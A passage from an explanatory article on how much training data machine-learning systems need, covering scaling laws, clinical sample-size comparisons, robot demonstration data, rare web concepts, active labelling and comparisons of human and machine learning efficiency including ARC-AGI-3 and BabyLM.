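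The amount of data needed also depends on how error is measured. The first two rows of the table describe the same networks and photographs, but an app that suggests five tags needs 4 times as much data to halve its failures, while one whose first tag must be right needs 9 times as much.

Changing the network or the training procedure moved the error curves up or down without changing their slopes. Two quite different word-prediction networks had the same exponent to within about 1%. A different training procedure lowered the character network's error by about 5% at every amount of data. On such a flat curve, that reduction is worth about 1.7 times as much data. Where extra data helps least, better methods are a more practical way to improve, if they can be found.

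Because the curves are regular, a developer can often forecast the result of training on a large collection from results on a small one. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes a *scaling law*, in this case a formula that predicts error from both the amount of data and the size of the network. The formula predicted the errors of full-sized networks on ImageNet and on a collection of Wikipedia articles to within about 5%, after being fitted to networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the examples.

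A pilot can still mislead if it uses too little data or too small a network. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks in the Baidu experiments did no better than guessing, so a developer might have given up just before errors began to fall. This problem mainly affects networks that start from random parameters. The already trained network that Barbu and colleagues adapted to ObjectNet improved from the first few photographs. If the network is too small, a developer might wrongly conclude that more data has stopped helping. One speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours, although larger networks kept improving well beyond that.

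The best-known scaling law for language models comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, describes one method that fixed the model's size and varied the amount of text, and another that fixed the computing budget and varied the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a model with twice the parameters should be trained on twice the text. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam,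 over seven points more than Gopher.

The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher and GPT-3 were trained on only one or two per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so the leading models of that time had too little text for their size. According to the survey, the rule only minimises training loss for a given training budget. Developers who expect many users now often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

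### Predicting the exponent for text

For years researchers could measure these exponents but not explain them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) proposed a formula for the exponent of text that depends on only two properties of the text. The formula applies when the bottleneck is data rather than model size or computing power.

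1. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. Even a perfect predictor that knows the previous n tokens has some uncertainty left. As n grows, that uncertainty falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks as n^(−γ).
2. Tokens that are far apart are less closely related. The correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^(−β).
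3. A correlation estimated from m tokens of training text has a random error of about 1/√m. The learner can detect the correlation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than that, which means that n must be below m^(1/(2β)). This is how far back the model can usefully look.
4. Suppose the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance. Its excess loss is then the uncertainty left at that distance. Putting m^(1/(2β)) in place of n in the first step gives an excess loss proportional to m^(−γ/(2β)).

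The exponent of the learning curve is therefore γ/(2β). Text has a flat learning curve if more distant words add information slowly (a small γ) and correlations between words fade quickly with distance (a large β), so that detecting them takes a lot of text.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both numbers in two collections. TinyStories consists of simple children's stories written by language models, and WikiText of Wikipedia articles.

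| Collection | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Text needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 137 times |

For TinyStories, a model must use context about 8.4 times as long to halve its excess loss, since 8.4^(−0.325) is about one half. Detecting correlations at 8.4 times the distance takes about 42 times as much text (8.4^1.76).

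To test the formula, the team trained networks of two common designs, GPT-2 and LLaMA, from scratch on growing portions of each collection. The learning curves had close to the predicted slopes. In a stricter test, the team compared the curves for predicting a token from the previous 5, 10 or 50 tokens. The theory implies that these curves should coincide after rescaling by the measured γ and β, and they roughly did.

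This is strong evidence, at least for small models on ordinary text, and it helps explain Baidu's finding that changing the network didn't change the exponent. The exponent seems to depend mostly on the data, as long as the network learns short-range patterns quickly. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and older methods not to do this, and so to have worse exponents. They also allow that some networks could have better exponents, since convolutional networks (which apply the same pattern detectors throughout the input) beat the predicted curve on artificial data with a nested structure.

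The evidence has some weak points. The team could not measure γ directly because there are too many possible word sequences, so they estimated it from the predictions of trained models. Several unrelated kinds of model gave matching values, which supports the estimate. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the team used the first. The WikiText exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025, so halving the excess loss could take anything from 65 to 390 times as much text. The models in these tests could use only a few dozen preceding tokens. It is unknown whether the formula holds for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention work by Barkeshli and others (2026) that found power laws in artificial data with no power-law structure of its own, so such a curve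 may also arise without the two properties of language.

### Simple and flexible methods on patient records

Hospitals that want to predict which patients will die or need surgery often have a few hundred or a few thousand records, and with so little data the choice of learning method can matter more than anything else. The traditional method is *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, such as age and blood pressure, and converts the sum into a probability. More flexible methods include neural networks and *random forests*, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

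Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, compared how much data five modelling methods need. They started with three groups of real patients, one with head and neck cancer, one with traumatic brain injury and one with minor head injury. They copied each group between 6 and 20 times to make a large artificial population, then generated new outcomes from a known model. Each of the five methods was used in turn to generate the outcomes, so that every method was also tested on data that suited it.

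They measured the amount of data in *events per variable*, the number of patients in the training data who had the outcome divided by the number of facts used to predict it. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They considered a method to have enough data when its AUC on its own training patients was less than 0.01 higher than on new patients.

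Logistic regression was stable at about 20 to 50 events per variable, but the flexible methods were often still unstable above 200. For the brain-injury patients, logistic regression needed 18 to 23 events per variable to reach the target. A random forest needed 163 even when another random forest had generated the outcomes, and in the other cases it never reached the target.

In the minor head injury group, 7.6% of patients had an abnormal scan, and the researchers used 12 variables to describe each patient. Twenty events per variable therefore requires 240 abnormal scans, or about 3,200 patients, which is almost exactly the size of the real group, while 200 events per variable requires about 32,000 patients.

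In that comparison, the same patients were copied up to 20 times, which is an odd way to imitate a large population, and the methods ran mostly on default settings. Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, repeated the comparison on 16 public datasets with 70,000 to a million records each, although half of these had been artificially enlarged from smaller ones. They measured how many records each method needed to come within 0.02 of the AUC it reached on the full dataset. XGBoost, in the table below, uses a method called boosting, in which it builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

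| Method | Median number of records needed | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 204 to 6,800 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 250 to 140,000 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 960 to 66,000 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 1,800 to 181,000 |

The ranking is similar, but each method is measured against its own best score, and logistic regression has the lowest. With all the data, XGBoost was ahead by 0.028 on average and was best or joint best on 14 of the 16 datasets. On one breast tumour dataset, logistic regression needed only 558 records to get close to its best score, but that score was no higher than 0.68 even with all 116,640 records. XGBoost reached 0.78 and needed about 19,700 records to get close to it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide a learner's error into the error of the best rule available to it and the excess over that. The simple method has a poor best rule but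 little excess error, while the flexible method has a better best rule but more excess error until there is enough data.

Two recent simulations confirm that flexible methods do worse than simpler ones on small samples, though how much worse depends heavily on the set-up. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, started from the sample size that guidelines recommend for logistic regression. On data that suited each method, boosting needed two to three times that size to reach the same accuracy, and random forests fell short of it even with 12 times. On data that matched none of the methods, logistic regression and boosting both needed 12 times the recommended size.

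In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) simulated predicting complications in pregnant women with pre-eclampsia, a condition that involves high blood pressure. The best possible AUC was 0.76. With 456 patients in the training data, versions of logistic regression averaged 0.74 to 0.75, random forests 0.69 to 0.72, and boosting with deep trees 0.67. The simulation generated outcomes from a logistic model, which favours logistic regression. More worryingly, with boosting, the risk estimate for a typical patient could vary by 88 percentage points depending on which 456 patients were in the training data. With ordinary logistic regression, it varied by 25 points, which is still a lot for a doctor deciding whether to transfer someone to a specialist hospital.

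### New settings and more recordings in old ones

All these curves measure data by the number of examples, as if examples were interchangeable. The subsets in the Baidu experiments were random samples, so larger subsets were also more varied. To separate the effects of amount and variety, researchers have to plan data collection so that the two vary independently.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, varied the amount and variety of training data for a robot arm that learns from recordings of people doing a task. The main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded the demonstrations with a portable, hand-held gripper. In total, the team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

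In the central experiment, the team recorded each task in 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each and up to 120 demonstrations per place. They trained separate systems on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 places, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations. They tested each system in eight new places with new objects. Testers did not choose which system ran next. They gave points for each step of the task, which the team converted to a score between 0 and 1.

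The shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places, but not in the number of demonstrations. Systems stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per place, which was about 400 for those trained in 8 places, 800 for 16 places and 1,600 for 32 places. Further recordings in the same places barely helped because, in Feldman's terms, they added examples but hardly any new kinds.

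Recording several objects in each place improved the scores when there were few places, but made almost no difference by 16 places. Handling new objects alone was easier. When the place stayed the same, training on eight different bottles or mice was enough to score above 0.8 with unfamiliar ones.

Based on this, Lin and colleagues proposed collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with one object per place. They tested the method on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places. Judging by the curves, the same number of demonstrations from one laboratory would have been far less useful, though easier to collect.

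The method only works if the image-processing model is pre-trained. When the team replaced the large model pre-trained on other pictures with the same network starting from random parameters, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Even a 90% success rate means a spill or a dropped charger in about one of every ten attempts. By the fitted power law, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 places, about 37 times as many, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per place. The team didn't test this forecast. It rests on six data points and assumes that the shortfall can shrink to zero, so the true number could be much higher. All four tasks were also fairly simple, so the same pattern may not hold for tasks that require more dexterity.

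### Concepts that are rare on the web

Developers of general image models take what is on the web, in whatever proportions it occurs there, rather than planning their data this way. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined how those proportions affect the resulting models. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, mostly objects but also scenes and activities, and counted how often each concept appeared in five web collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic image tagger detected it.

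The team compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can then recognise a category from its name alone. The other 24 generate pictures from text. In both types, each tenfold increase in the number of training pictures of a concept improved performance on that concept by roughly the same amount. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

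This may be the same law that Hestness and colleagues found. With an exponent of 0.1, three tenfold increases in data reduce an error of 80% to 64%, then 50%, then 40%. When measurements are noisy, those drops of 16, 14 and 10 points are hard to tell from equal steps. A straight line also can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

A more serious difficulty is that the team compared different concepts instead of changing how often any one of them appeared. Things that are rare on the web, such as the wormsnake or the tropical kingbird, may also be harder to tell from their relatives. Two checks help with this. In the first, the team removed the 50 million pictures that most resembled the test pictures from a collection of 200 million. Performance fell considerably, but the models still did better on common concepts than on rare ones. In the second, the team used models trained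 on 30 million pieces of *synthetic data*, meaning examples generated by a model or program rather than recorded from the world. The designers of that collection, not the web, had set how often each concept appeared, and the pattern was the same. Frequency itself seems likely to matter, though perhaps less than the raw comparison implies.

The counts show why collecting more data from the web is an inefficient way to fill gaps. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in all of them, even though their makers had gathered and filtered them quite differently. Correlations between the four collections that the team compared ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and caption shared no listed concept.

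To test how models handle rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!" from the 290 rarest concepts, with 130,000 pictures whose labels they checked by hand. The test is a kind of distribution shift, because it gives equal weight to things that the training data barely covers. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, however, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

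That fits the later success of Meta's larger model on ObjectNet. If one of a company's rare cases has a few thousand pictures online, the next general model will probably handle it better than the last. But larger web collections are unlikely to contain pictures that exist only inside factories or hospitals.

### Choosing which examples to label

A developer who can choose which examples to label can need far fewer labels. For the rule "ripe if softer than a" from the previous section, a learner needs 369 random labelled fruits to find the cut-off with 1% error and 95% confidence. If the developer has 369 unlabelled fruits and can easily measure their hardness, an expert can label them all by tasting only nine. The developer lines the fruits up from soft to hard, and the expert tastes the middle one. If it is ripe, every softer fruit is ripe too, so the expert next tastes the middle one of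 the harder half, and so on. Halving the error takes twice as many fruits but only one more tasting.

The error thus falls exponentially with the number of labels, faster than any power law. Real tasks are rarely so orderly, but Cagnetta and colleagues note that Sorscher and others (2022) beat power-law scaling, in theory and in practice, by carefully selecting the training data.

Banko and Brill had already tried selecting which examples to label for their confusable words. They trained ten versions of a learner on different samples from a million labelled words and ran all ten on unlabelled text. A correct label was likely to be informative where the ten disagreed. Their first attempt took only the most disputed cases, which gave a sample with too many difficult ones. They then took half of the new examples from the disputed cases and half at random. This method was more accurate than random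 choice alone for the same number of labels, and its advantage grew as the pool of unlabelled text grew from 5 million to 100 million words.

Selection of this kind reduces the number of recordings that need labels, but not the number that have to be made. It suits a hospital with a large archive of scans and too few specialists to label them. It does little for a company whose archive contains no examples of the rare case. That company has to choose where to make new recordings, as Lin and colleagues did with their 32 places.

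Banko and Brill also tested whether they could do without the extra labels. When all ten versions agreed on a word, the researchers accepted that answer as a label and added it to the training data. On "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with text from the first 100 million words. With 500 million words, it fell to 95.9%, below its starting level. Training on correct labels for the full billion words gave 98.8%.

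## Comparisons between people and machines learning from few examples

A learning curve shows how one machine improves with data, but not whether another learner could do more with the same data. People are the obvious comparison. A network that starts from random parameters can need thousands of times as much experience as a person to learn the same skill. Large pre-trained models do much better, and by late 2026 the best could work out an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person.

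Researchers disagree about why people can learn from so few examples. If it is mostly because of what they already know, more pre-training should let machines learn from as few. If brains use a better learning method, a company that is short of data may have to wait for somebody to discover it. Several start-ups were founded to look for such a method.

### The usual contrasts

The best-known comparison is in language learning. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, allows at most 100 million words. This is a generous round estimate of how many words a child has heard by about age 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that current large models typically train on trillions. Alibaba's Qwen 3, for example, was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

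In games, the usual example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first learned from 971,000 recorded human games of about ten minutes each, or 18 years of play. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals and others, 2019) gives speeds that imply about 110,000 seconds of new play every second, or roughly 13,300 years in total.

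| Skill | A person | A machine | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 million words | 36 trillion tokens | 300,000 |
| Driving | 30 hours of lessons, or about 900 miles | Billions of miles | Millions |
| StarCraft II | Under a year of play | 13,300 years of play | Over 13,000 |

These ratios are real, but people start with relevant knowledge that the machines lack. A learner driver has spent 17 years judging distances and watching traffic. A new StarCraft player already knows what an army is, whereas AlphaStar started with only the recorded games.

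### Learning a letter from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum ran a more controlled test in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They used Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters that was also the source of the one-off characters in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Adults saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character, had to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else, and were wrong 4.5% of the time. The best neural network in the comparison was wrong 8% of the time and a more standard one 13.5%, although both had trained on characters from 30 other alphabets.

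A program that Lake and colleagues designed for the task was wrong only 3.3% of the time. It represents a character as a series of pen strokes. Given one example, it infers which strokes probably produced it, then calculates how likely the same strokes, drawn a little differently, are to produce each of the 20 candidates.

A machine can match people at learning from a single example if its prior assumptions suit the task. Here the researchers supplied those assumptions by choosing strokes as the building blocks and fitting the program to recordings of pen movements, while the networks had only the finished pictures. Assumptions about strokes help with letters but wouldn't help a program recognize cups. The adults in the test also had prior knowledge, from decades of reading and writing, so their 4.5% error rate doesn't show how well people learn from nothing.

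### Taking away what players know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, takes a key and opens a door. Players received no instructions. The team then changed how the game looked or how its ladders worked, but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

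| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textures disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Pictures mislead, with ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Disguised platforms and ladders, each with a different look | 7.6 minutes |
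| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual cues masked | 20 minutes |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players, but it mattered less than the more general assumptions that things which stand out are worth visiting and that things which look alike behave alike. With every visual cue masked, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original game. So many gave up that the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could solve the game only by memorising it.

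The game was too large for the learning programs of the time, so the comparison between people and machines used a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. A program that started with no knowledge and was built to favor surprising outcomes as it explored needed about 4 million key presses in each version.

This experiment is good evidence that prior assumptions matter, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained. Hiding the cues cut people's advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. The players still knew about gravity, solid objects and arrow keys, and the experiment can't show how much of the remaining advantage came from those assumptions and how much from a better way of learning.

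Machines that learn from scratch have also improved greatly since 2018. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and others described in 2024, builds a model of a game as it plays and uses that model to plan ahead. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. But on Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to search for them sensibly, it scored about 100 points, compared with almost 70,000 for people.

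### A childhood's worth of words

BabyLM tests the language contrast by limiting models to the amount of language a child gets. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. They can go through the text up to ten times and use as much computing power as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Many of the tests check grammar, for instance by having the model pick the correct sentence from two nearly identical ones.

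The results suggest that learning grammar doesn't take trillions of words. The organisers reported that the winning models in the first round, in 2023, outperformed some models trained on trillions. In the 2025 round, a model by Edman and Fraser won the 10-million-word track for language tasks. It learns by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changes during training. However, talking like a twelve-year-old takes much more than doing well on grammar tests. The models also lack much of what training on trillions of words provides, such as facts and the ability to pick up new tasks from instructions.

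The simple way adults talk to small children does not seem to explain how children learn language from so little data either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on such speech did not consistently improve a model's grammar. Many entrants in the 2023 BabyLM Challenge tried ordering the text from easy to hard, mostly without success. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, the organisers' report on the 2024 round, reports that models which used more computation tended to score higher. Developers can apparently get more from the same data by using more computing power.

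### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The most direct current comparison is between experienced people and pre-trained models playing games that are new to both. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how efficiently machines learn new tasks, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a click, and must discover both the rules and the goal. The designers allowed only assumptions that nearly everyone shares, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals, and they left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people, and thinking time between moves does not count.

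People can solve all the games. In March the leading models scored below 1%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Part of the problem was memory, because in the standard set-up a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's scores tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize now reports results for both set-ups and calls the second a provider adapter. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

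| Model | Standard set-up | With its own reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest in the standard set-up, at 81.2%. The last column seems a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan.

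This doesn't require the largest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an open model running offline on a single graphics card scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The model learned about each test game only from its context and from files where it recorded the rules it had confirmed or ruled out.

On short, abstract games, pre-trained machines now learn at least as quickly as people. The result covers sessions of about 20 minutes at most, in worlds with very few kinds of object. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it impressive but asks how robust the ability is outside such tests. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games are. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could generate millions of puzzles similar to the foundation's earlier ones and train on them. During a test on those earlier puzzles, Gemini 3 used the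 right code for the colours without being told it. If something similar happened with the new games, the models' good prior assumptions came from extensive practice.

Pre-training clearly helps on the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. On the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, Frieder's system scored 87.22%, while a small model trained from scratch scored 35.69%. But training from scratch works better than it once seemed to. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that scored 44% on the first and easiest version after training on only about 1,000 puzzles.

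### Unfair comparison or better algorithm?

One side of the dispute attributes most of the gap to comparing experienced people with inexperienced networks. On this view, thirty hours of driving lessons are like a short fine-tuning run after 17 years of pre-training, and evolution contributed some of the learning before that.

The argument also applies to language. A child hears few words but takes in a huge amount of data through the eyes. Koch and others (2006) measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between what the two eyes see, a child's eyes send about 2.4 × 10^15 bits over 200 million waking seconds to age 12. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens gets about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, at roughly four bits per token after compression, so by this count the child has had about 15 times as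 much data.

Size may also matter, because in the scaling laws described earlier, a larger model needs less data to reach a given loss. A brain has around 150 trillion connections, while a Tesla computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has room for at most about 32 billion parameters. If a connection counts as one parameter, which is a guess, the driver's brain is over 4,000 times larger than the car's network.

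Steven Byrnes, who researches how AI might come to work like a brain, accepts that comparing a teenager's lessons with a company's driving data is unfair, but argues that a fair comparison would still favour the teenager. According to Byrnes, no general learning algorithm known today would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in real cars with very little instruction. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

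Defenders of current methods answer that a large enough model might learn to drive from as little data as a person does, but wouldn't fit in a car. That explains why nobody sells such a car, but it explains less well why nobody has shown such a driver in a simulator, where the model could be any size. Still, Byrnes's argument depends on an experiment that nobody seems to have run in full, and companies have had little reason to limit themselves to a childhood's worth of data when they could collect more.

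Byrnes also says that people born blind or deafblind become as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. This is a serious problem for the argument from visual data. If vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, as Byrnes estimates, a blind child gets less than 2.4 × 10^13 bits, under a sixth of the text collection. The evidence from blindness is much stronger than the evidence from deafblindness, because few people are born deafblind, many of them have other conditions that affect development, and Helen Keller, the most famous example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

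The blindness evidence leaves evolution as a possible source of prior assumptions. But evolution can't have passed on much stored experience, because the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which is 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only part of it concerns the brain. Evolution must have supplied something compact, such as a layout for the brain, a set of drives like curiosity, or a way of learning. The two sides then nearly agree, since a compact inheritance that makes all later learning faster is very close to what Byrnes means by a better algorithm.

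They still disagree about what is missing. Defenders of current methods expect it to consist of familiar parts, such as learned models of the world and replay of past experience, which need less data but more computation. Byrnes replies that imagined practice should count as experience, because people take in nothing new while replaying a chess game in their heads and so have to fit that practice into the same few years. By that standard, all of AlphaStar's 13,300 years count.

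Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, leaves open whether today's machine learning systems learn the way people do. These systems train on far more data than any person encounters, using procedures that have no known counterpart in the brain. But nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn, so Rothschild considers the systems a reasonable provisional model of human learning.

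### What would separate the two views

The clearest test would be to run Byrnes's own thought experiment in a driving simulator. A known algorithm would get a childhood's worth of varied experience and then 30 hours of lessons, with no limit on model size or computing power. If it learned to drive, that would show that prior experience and scale are enough, while failure would favour Byrnes's view, particularly if larger models failed in the same way as smaller ones.

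Researchers can already run cheaper experiments. One would keep BabyLM's 100 million words fixed and increase only the model's size and computation. If the results approach those of an older child in conversation and reasoning as well as grammar, the earlier models were mostly held back by their size and computation. Another would add pictures and sound. If children learn words quickly because they have seen what the words refer to, a model should need fewer words when they come with pictures. In the 2024 round, no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' baseline models. That counts slightly against the sensory explanation, though still images with captions are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings.

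Games that broke the assumptions ARC-AGI-3 deliberately keeps could separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of learning method. Ordinary experience would be little help in a game where objects vanish, gravity changes direction and similar things behave differently. If people still learned much faster than a machine starting from nothing, they would have to be using a better method. But players wandered almost at random in Dubey and colleagues' fully masked game, which suggests that people's advantage would shrink a lot.

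Skills that take weeks to learn would test whether a learner keeps improving over that time, which a 20-minute game doesn't. People keep improving at a job, while the parameters of most models stay fixed after training. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, gave a model with fixed parameters 72 chess lessons and a method for turning them into a textbook it could consult. It reached a better position out of the opening than the same model without the textbook in 69% of their games, and its answers to questions about the lessons kept improving as it processed more videos. Giving the same lessons to people who already know the rules of chess would show whether they gain more from each one than the model did.

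## Experiments on making up for scarce data

A company that is short of examples can start from a model already trained on other data, generate artificial examples, or use more computing power on the examples it has. All of these reduce the number of examples it needs, some by a factor of ten or more, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the task.

### Pre-training and examples in the prompt

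A pre-trained model has already learned to recognize words or edges, so it needs examples only of what is particular to the task. A developer can put a few of these examples in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, instead of fine-tuning the model on them. The model then infers the pattern from the prompt, and its parameters stay fixed.

One way to measure the saving is to count how many labels another system needs to outperform a general model that has had none. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, did this for Jev, the general model that Šuppa and Kopčan tested on 46 language tasks. They compared it with DeBERTa, a smaller language model that they fine-tuned on increasing numbers of labels.

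| Task | Labels DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev |
|---|---|
| Recognising hate speech | 100 to 250 |
| Identifying what a user wants, HWU64 collection | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Identifying what a user wants, CLINC150 collection | No clear lead even with the full training set |

DeBERTa is pre-trained, so a network trained from scratch would need more data. But each question offered only 3 to 22 possible answers, which is easier than choosing among all 150 categories in CLINC150.

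Jev probably lost its lead so early on hate speech because people disagree about what counts as hate speech, so the labels follow the kind of hidden convention that Šuppa and Kopčan describe. Combining labels with pre-training also works well. Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 4 billion parameters, which overtook Jev with at most 100 labels on two of the five tasks and at most 2,500 on all five, though only barely on CLINC150.

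When labels are very scarce, putting them in a model's prompt works better than training a classifier on them. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), Jev's prompt included the labelled examples most similar to each new case, up to 20 at a time. With five labels per category to draw on, this beat a classifier trained on the same labels by 7.5 to 7.9 percentage points, but the lead shrank to about 2.5 points with 100 per category. One drawback is that every request sends other customers' texts to whoever runs the model.

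Pre-training can save labels on images too. In *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, a model fine-tuned on 10% of the labelled scans for one lung condition outperformed other models fine-tuned on all of them, although some of those models were also pre-trained. But needing few labels doesn't make a model safe to use elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of systems that examine the cornea, warns that a model that transfers efficiently can carry over one scanner's quirks just as easily. A hospital with few labelled scans is also less likely to notice these errors.

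### Where pre-training saves little

Pre-training has been much less reliable on EEG, recordings of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares large pre-trained networks with EEGNet, a small network that learns each task from scratch. When the task was to detect which movement a person was imagining, pre-training closed at most a fifth of the gap between the scores of an untrained version of the large network and EEGNet. For the brain's brief responses to a stimulus, it closed almost none of the gap. Increasing the pre-training budget fivefold or using a network more than five times as large barely changed these results.

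The same models matched or beat EEGNet at classifying sleep and at clinical tasks. Pre-training on little more than the strength of each frequency, and how the frequencies relate across electrodes, worked as well as pre-training on the original recordings, which may help explain the difference. Sleep stages differ strongly in their mix of frequencies, whereas a brief response depends on timing. The models apparently learned the patterns that dominate the recordings, but some tasks depend on fainter ones.

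*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) reports more favourable results, with pre-trained models outperforming strong task-specific networks on most of 57 tasks. However, pre-training helped less, and less consistently, when less labelled data was available, which limits its use as a remedy for scarce labels. Results also differ between models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the BIOT model did no better on five EEG tasks with pre-training than without it.

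### Solving ciphers without solved examples

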